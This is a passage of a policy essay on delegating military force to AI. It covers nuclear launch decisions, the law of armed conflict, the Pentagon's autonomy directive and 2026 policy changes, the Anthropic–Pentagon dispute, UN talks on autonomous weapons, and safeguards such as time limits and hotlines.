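AI could also help before a crisis. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, proposes using capable models to explore many possible conflicts and find where escalation tends to get out of control. Payne's results suggest checking the models against real human behaviour first.

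### Minutes to decide on nuclear war

Responding to a nuclear warning is the extreme case, because a mistake could kill millions. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. If detecting and assessing the attack takes ten minutes, and sending the order and launching take another ten, a president has ten minutes to decide. If the missile comes from a submarine 15 minutes away, the same delays leave no time to decide. Hypersonic gliders could make it harder to tell where an attack is heading.

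That deadline exists only if the leader intends to launch before the warheads land, mainly to avoid losing missiles in fixed silos. Submarines at sea would survive, so a country that has them can decide later, and the time pressure is partly a choice. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the more confident states are that their forces would survive a first strike, the less likely they are to adopt AI in dangerous ways.

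On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that one American missile had been launched, then four more, and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had a few minutes to judge whether the warning was real. Tension was high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, as a review of *Army of None* recounts. Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved hundreds of missiles, and that he did not trust the new satellite system. His job was to report, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed an attack.

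Invented numbers can illustrate Petrov's reasoning. Suppose that in a tense month the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000, and that the satellites raise a false alarm one day in 1,000. The chance that an alarm is real is then about 9 per cent. If a false alarm is 100 times as likely as a real attack to show only five missiles, a five-missile alarm has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. On these assumptions, Petrov's own estimate of 50 per cent was much too high. Software could have done the calculation instantly, but only if somebody had considered beforehand what a five-missile attack would mean and allowed for the satellites being wrong.

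Perimeter, the Soviet system that Western writers call the "dead hand", dealt with the same time pressure differently. People who worked on it say the Soviet Union put it on duty in 1985. The leadership could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it had lost contact with the high command, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles.

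By these accounts, Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, so the system is a weaker precedent for automated launch than its nickname suggests. The people who built Perimeter also thought it would make a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who was sure of retaliation would not have to launch on an uncertain warning. But it relied on a few sensors and an isolated crew working during a nuclear attack.

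Governments may still be tempted to automate if doing so strengthens their threats. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Payne cites their earlier experiments, which suggested that automated threats may be more credible because they leave people less control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to delegate a nuclear launch, and that the greater risk is that arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed will make people more likely to choose war.

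Kimball fears that software will give leaders a menu of options and distort what they know, which is the triage trap applied to nuclear weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* is more hopeful. Today, a president who wants to spare certain targets has almost no time to ask for a new plan, and a decision tool might work one out and estimate the civilian deaths. This argument assumes the president has already decided to retaliate. The tool would be less help with the question Petrov faced, which was whether an attack was happening at all.

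### Pledges on nuclear use

Every nuclear-armed state except North Korea and Israel has said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The pledges, collected in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, differ in scope. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions, which would include the analysis that reaches a president. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's 2024 statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. Under that narrower wording, software could write the warning assessment and rank the options as long as a person gave the order.

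The Trump administration repeated the broader American promise in May 2026. Russia says that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, but opposes writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI also found, in *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), that states lack shared definitions. According to the Arms Control Association, the main nuclear powers were not holding talks on how to put the principle into practice.

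Donald Trump and Xi appeared to go further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported the American account, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave to CNBC the next day. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that "SI", the administration's term for AI, should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

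The word "major" leaves out the small automatic replies that could grow into a larger clash. At their September meeting in Washington, Xi asked for regular contact between the two militaries to help prevent crises, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* That request was more relevant to these smaller exchanges.

Kimball proposes talks on building automated "firebreaks" into command systems to block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. These would resemble the Chicago exchange's five-second pause, except that each government would have to install its own. A firebreak would be useful to a government even if its rival had none, because it would stop the government's own machines from answering a mistaken attack with a larger one.

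## Law and rules on delegating the use of force

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the law of armed conflict applies to every attack, whatever carries it out. Three of its rules bear most on delegation:

- *Distinction.* Forces may direct attacks only at military targets, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- *Proportionality.* Forces may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
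- *Precaution.* Whoever plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions states these rules most fully. The United States never ratified it but accepts the basic rules as binding.

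### Judging attacks in advance

The rules do not specify how long before an attack a person must make these judgments. An artillery officer makes them about a minute before the shell lands, and the planner of a long cruise missile strike makes them half an hour or more before impact. Delegation can lengthen this gap, and it means the person judges everything that might fit a description instead of one target. Whether that is lawful depends largely on how much the facts can change between the judgment and the attack.

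Suppose the captain of a frigate on the open sea, far from any air route, expects a missile attack and switches the defensive gun to automatic for two hours. Almost nothing except a missile would dive at the ship at several hundred metres a second, so the captain can satisfy the rule of distinction by setting the gun's targeting criteria. The expected civilian harm is close to zero, and saving the ship easily outweighs it. As precautions, the captain can check shipping and flight plans, warn friendly aircraft and keep a sailor at the switch. The captain's assessment will almost certainly still hold two hours later, so it makes little difference that nobody judges each missile separately.

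Suppose a commander sends 20 armed drones to hunt armoured vehicles for two hours in a city district where people still live. The law protects armoured ambulances and crews who are trying to surrender, but a camera may not be able to distinguish them from lawful targets. The proportionality of an attack changes by the hour, because a vehicle in a closed depot at 3 a.m. may be next to a bread queue at noon. The military advantage of destroying one more vehicle also shrinks if the enemy has begun to withdraw. A drone without a link to its operator can cancel its attack only for reasons that someone anticipated.

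The commander could set stricter criteria, such as attacking only if nobody is visible within 50 metres. That is a real judgment made in advance, and a drone that followed it reliably might harm fewer civilians than a tired pilot. But the drone's camera cannot see people inside the building next to the vehicle, so the commander would have to know which buildings were empty and would stay empty. The mission may be lawful, but probably only with such tight limits on area, time and target that it starts to resemble the frigate's.

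### Who answers for a mistake

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that nobody may be responsible when one kills civilians unlawfully. War crimes generally require intent or, in some courts, recklessness, but the programmer may have written the code years earlier, and the commander may have deployed a system that had passed its tests. Commanders are also liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about, but a machine cannot commit a crime. According to Just Security, if a drone swarm hunts down a scattered tank formation, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

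One reply is that a person always decides to activate the weapon. A commander who sends a weapon into a city knowing that it cannot tell a bus from a troop carrier has launched an indiscriminate attack, and the result follows directly from that choice. A state is also responsible for what its forces do, whether or not any individual intended it. These replies deal well with reckless use, but less well with cases where everybody acted reasonably and the software failed in a way that no test had revealed.

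Human decisions do not guarantee accountability either. US Central Command found no negligence in the shooting down of the British Tornado in 2003. No court convicted anyone over Iran Air Flight 655, though the United States paid compensation in 1996 without admitting liability. So a weapon that fires without human approval may leave victims no worse off in practice. Better records would help whether or not a person approves each strike. If a weapon stores what it detected, which criteria it applied and who set them, an investigator can trace a bad strike back to a person's choice.

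### Being killed by a machine

The dignity objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines lack morality and are not themselves mortal, and so should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, people are wronged if they are killed without any human having considered whether they should die. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

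A common reply is that most people killed in war already die without anyone considering them individually. An artillery crew never sees the people it hits, and at least one user of Lavender gave the men on its list little consideration. Another reply is that accuracy matters more. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated targeting can allow weapons to strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". If that is so, insisting on a human decision would mean accepting more civilian deaths in order to change how the others die.

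The findings from Somalia do not support the accuracy argument, and good comparisons of error rates are scarce. The argument would be very strong if the evidence supported it. The comparison with artillery is weaker than it looks, because the crew's commander still decided to attack a particular place at a particular time. The objection applies strongly to weapons that pick out people by category, such as men carrying rifles, but hardly at all to a gun that fires at missiles. This is a reason for the law to treat the two differently.

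### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A 2018 American government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term with no fixed level that suits every situation. The directive does not require a human in the loop, and the current text does not contain the phrase, although many people, including some officials, believe that it has this requirement.

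Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, so practice could change without a revision, but the statement may be a fair description of practice so far. Just Security knows of no report that the United States has deployed an offensive weapon that chooses its own targets, though officials have not publicly confirmed whether the military has developed one.

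The main safeguard is a review by senior officials. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three officials must approve it again before the military fields it. They check, among other things, that:

- the weapon completes its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks for instructions;
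- its design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", but a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver. Several kinds of system do not need the review.

| System | Senior review |
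|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a target an operator picked | No |
| Supervised gun defending a crewed ship or an occupied base against incoming missiles | No |
| Supervised gun defending deployed uncrewed vessels against objects | No |
| The same gun, set to fire automatically at people | Yes |
| Drone sent to find and attack any tank of a certain model | Yes |
| Software that recommends targets to a person | Outside the directive |
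| Cyber weapon | Outside the directive |

The defensive exemptions fit the record of guns such as Phalanx fairly well. They allow only objects to be targeted, not people, and for ships and bases they apply only to attacks that are time-critical or large enough to saturate the defence. They also require a supervisor who can end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". A Phalanx supervisor can rarely stop the first shot, so the exemptions depend more on the narrow class of targets than on the supervisor.

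Under the directive, a drone is autonomous if it may attack any tank of a certain model, but not if it is sent after a particular formation. The directive defines a formation as a "specific target group" and states that a type of tank is not such a group. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on the formation still being recognisable when the drone arrives.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the reviewers decide what is acceptable. A fixed number would not suit every weapon, since one wrong shot in 1,000 is more dangerous in a city than in a desert. But without a published figure, outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are.

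The gap for targeting software is probably more important today. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose treating any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as a weapon system, including every military AI agent whose actions can lead to a kill. They want the United States to adopt autonomy faster, so they are not trying to slow such software down. Their definition would cover future systems that direct many drones at once, but including every agent whose actions can lead to a kill might also cover an analyst's search tool. Three senior officials could not seriously review all 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon reported as of February 2026. Testing rules for targeting software would be more workable. They could have required someone to check whether Maven detected outdated intelligence before Central Command relied on it to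 do so.

### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine but did not announce it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

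The same doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two positions are compatible because the chapter describes the future, while the official was describing the present. A doctrine chapter does not authorise any particular weapon, which would still have to go through the directive's review.

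On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires Directive 3000.09 to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. It calls for AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and keeps commanders accountable for lawful use, but it also directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

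Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week later to ask how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and civilian harm. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied civilians so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. This risk gives the military a self-interested reason to test weapons carefully, because losing an air base could harm the United States more than using a slower weapon would.

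The 90-day period ended on 3 September. No new directive had become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the published policy. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, but the law requires it to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days.

Congress may act first. The Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill in June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). They would:

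- write the directive's review process into law;
- require weapons to allow human supervision, intervention or termination, and manual control if something fails;
- require records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so the draft regulates them without trying to stop them. Its supervision requirement may conflict with the goal of maximizing use, because militaries want such weapons largely for places where jamming cuts the link to the operator, and nobody can supervise a drone that cannot receive a signal. The rule is workable if a drone that stops by itself after a set time counts as having a method of termination. Otherwise, it would exclude many of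 the weapons the committee wants the military to use.

The database and the records are the most useful parts because little of the evidence on these systems is public. The office that would test the weapons in realistic conditions is a weak point because the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

The Pentagon is already short of staff to carry out its existing rules. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that use AI to follow the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI. In October the Government Accountability Office reported that 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were unfinished in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). It also reported that the division responsible had filled three of its ten posts by February. A council meant to help the services solve problems with responsible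 AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department told the auditors they had difficulties during that time that more collaboration might have eased.

The auditors surveyed only ten projects, some of them at an early stage. KJZZ reports that six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and that four considered their projects' requirements out of line with the department's principles for responsible AI. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, which come from a memo and are not binding in the way a department instruction is. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* recommended a clear role and meeting schedule for the council, and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed but had not made the changes by 22 October. It had also told the auditors that it was unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation.

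### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic, whose model Claude the military used in Iran, refused to let the Pentagon use the model for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*.

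The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. It argues that elected leaders and commanders, not a company, should decide how the military fights, and that the law and its own directive already govern weapons. An official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Commanders also cannot base their plans on software that a supplier might withdraw during a war. The June memorandum therefore directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a military AI system without the government's approval.

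Much of this is persuasive, since few people would want a contractor to have a veto over a ship's defences. But it leaves Amodei's point about reliability unanswered, and that is a factual question that testing could help settle. A maker often knows its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does. Punishing a company for stating them gives other companies a reason to keep quiet, which would leave the Pentagon's reviewers knowing less about what they were approving.

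Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco provisionally blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public stance. In April a federal appeals court in Washington, hearing a parallel case under a different law, declined to suspend the Pentagon's label while it considered the case. These were early rulings, and neither court was deciding whether the military may build autonomous weapons, which is a question for Congress, the Pentagon and international negotiators.

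### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. The members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution that called for negotiations.

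The convention's review conference met from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

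The result is a two-year mandate for a group of government experts to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The agreement makes some progress by setting the experts a task and a deadline, but it places no new restriction on any weapon, and the countries that blocked negotiations this year can block a treaty in 2028.

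The International Committee of the Red Cross, which oversees the Geneva Conventions, said that the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants a treaty with two parts. The first would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and those that directly target people. The second would restrict all others, and the organisation set out how in 2021:

- limit targets to objects that are military by their nature;
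- limit how long, how widely and how often a weapon may attack, so that a person can exercise judgment over each specific attack;
- use the weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- ensure that people can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

These rules would probably allow the frigate's gun but not the hunt through the city. They would also prohibit attacks on propane tanks, which the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia was apparently searching for, because such tanks are not military by nature. The main difference from the American directive is that the Red Cross requires human judgment about a specific attack, whereas the directive allows commanders to exercise it when they decide where and when to use a weapon.

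America's allies use similarly flexible language. The Cove, an Australian Army journal, quotes Britain's policy of control through "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Such wording helps governments agree, but it also makes it hard to show that a government has broken its commitments.

Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other countries did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be strict and quickly agreed, but it would probably not bind the countries furthest ahead in developing them. Members may also leave if they feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to quit the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

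### Limits on area, time and targets

A military can adopt most of these limits without waiting for a treaty. Limits on area and time are the most valuable, because a commander's knowledge of a place goes out of date. If a tank formation scatters at 30 km/h, after five minutes the tanks could be anywhere within 2.5 km, an area of about 20 square kilometres. After 20 minutes they could be anywhere within 10 km, an area of about 314 square kilometres.

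Suppose also that each square kilometre contains 100 civilian vehicles and that the drones mistake one in 1,000 of them for a tank.

| Delay | Area to search | Civilian vehicles | Wrong targets | Share of all targets, if the drones find all five tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 km² | 2,000 | 2 | 29% |
| 20 minutes | 314 km² | 31,400 | 31 | 86% |

These invented numbers show why a drone that arrives late should turn back or ask for instructions instead of widening its search. They also show that a time limit is not enough in a populated area, where even the five-minute search picks a wrong target more than a quarter of the time. In a desert with one civilian vehicle per square kilometre, the same drones would pick a wrong target in about one in 50 five-minute searches.

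Restricting a weapon to one class of target works well if its sensors can recognise that class by something civilian objects lack, such as the speed and dive of a missile. Restricting it to tanks is less safe because the sensors could mistake an ambulance or a burnt-out wreck for a working tank. Restricting it to "vehicles near the front line" barely limits what it can attack.

### Automatic stops

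An automatic mode can be set to switch off after an hour unless an officer renews it. In 2003 such a timer might have saved Lieutenant Nathan White, because someone would have had to justify keeping Patriot in automatic mode through weeks when almost no missiles came. It would not have saved the crew of the Tornado, because soldiers fired at that plane themselves.

A cap on the number of shots limits the damage from recurring faults. If unusual radar conditions would cause ten mistaken attacks in a day, a weapon that needs permission to fire more than two shots would make only two of them. Against a saturation attack, the same cap would leave a ship defenceless within seconds, so it suits weapons that attack, not those that intercept missiles. Alternatively, the cap could apply only to slow or climbing objects, which are more likely to be aircraft than missiles.

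The right response to a lost link also depends on the weapon. A drone looking for targets should stop or come home, as the directive effectively requires when a weapon cannot complete its attack as intended. A ship's gun should keep working, or the enemy could disarm it by jamming. But if drones stop when they lose the link, the enemy can also protect its tanks by jamming. A military that cannot accept this will probably want the drone to continue, and should at least confine it to an area without civilians.

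### Hotlines

Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 their navies agreed on signals and rules of behaviour to keep ships and aircraft from colliding or provoking one another. Similar arrangements could cover uncrewed vessels, such as a signal that operators have lost control of a drone or a minimum distance between armed boats.

A telephone call takes minutes, and the hypothetical clash in the strait went through four steps in about one minute. A hotline would therefore not prevent the first exchange of fire, but it might prevent the next one if the machines had stopped for long enough for people to talk. A hotline also fails if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In 2022, India took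 two days to admit that it had accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, even though the two countries had a military hotline.

### Gaining time without AI

Forces can also reduce the need for fast decisions. With a radar aircraft overhead, an operator who needs 15 seconds for each approval could deal with about 30 supersonic sea-skimming missiles instead of one, if the aircraft could track them all and the ship's interceptors could reach them. Such aircraft are expensive, and an enemy will try to shoot them down first.

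Dispersal and hardening instead limit the damage when a defense misses its target. One missile that scatters bomblets may destroy two dozen fighters parked together in the open. Destroying the same fighters in separate concrete shelters would take about two dozen accurate hits, and if they were spread across several airfields, the enemy would also have to find them.

Limiting the damage an attack would do can change whether a human check is worth making. For the mobile launcher near houses, a check prevented a harm of 2.5 and caused a loss of 3.6. Suppose the launcher threatens an air base, and dispersal and shelters built years earlier cut the damage from its missile by a third. The loss from checking falls to 2.4, which is less than the harm prevented, so the check becomes worthwhile.

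By the same arithmetic, a check would be worth making for the ship in the missile defence example only if the loss from a missed engagement fell from 200 to about 1.3, and no armour could achieve that. Dispersal also has drawbacks, since every extra airfield needs fuel, guards and its own air defences, and scattered units depend more on communications that an enemy can jam.
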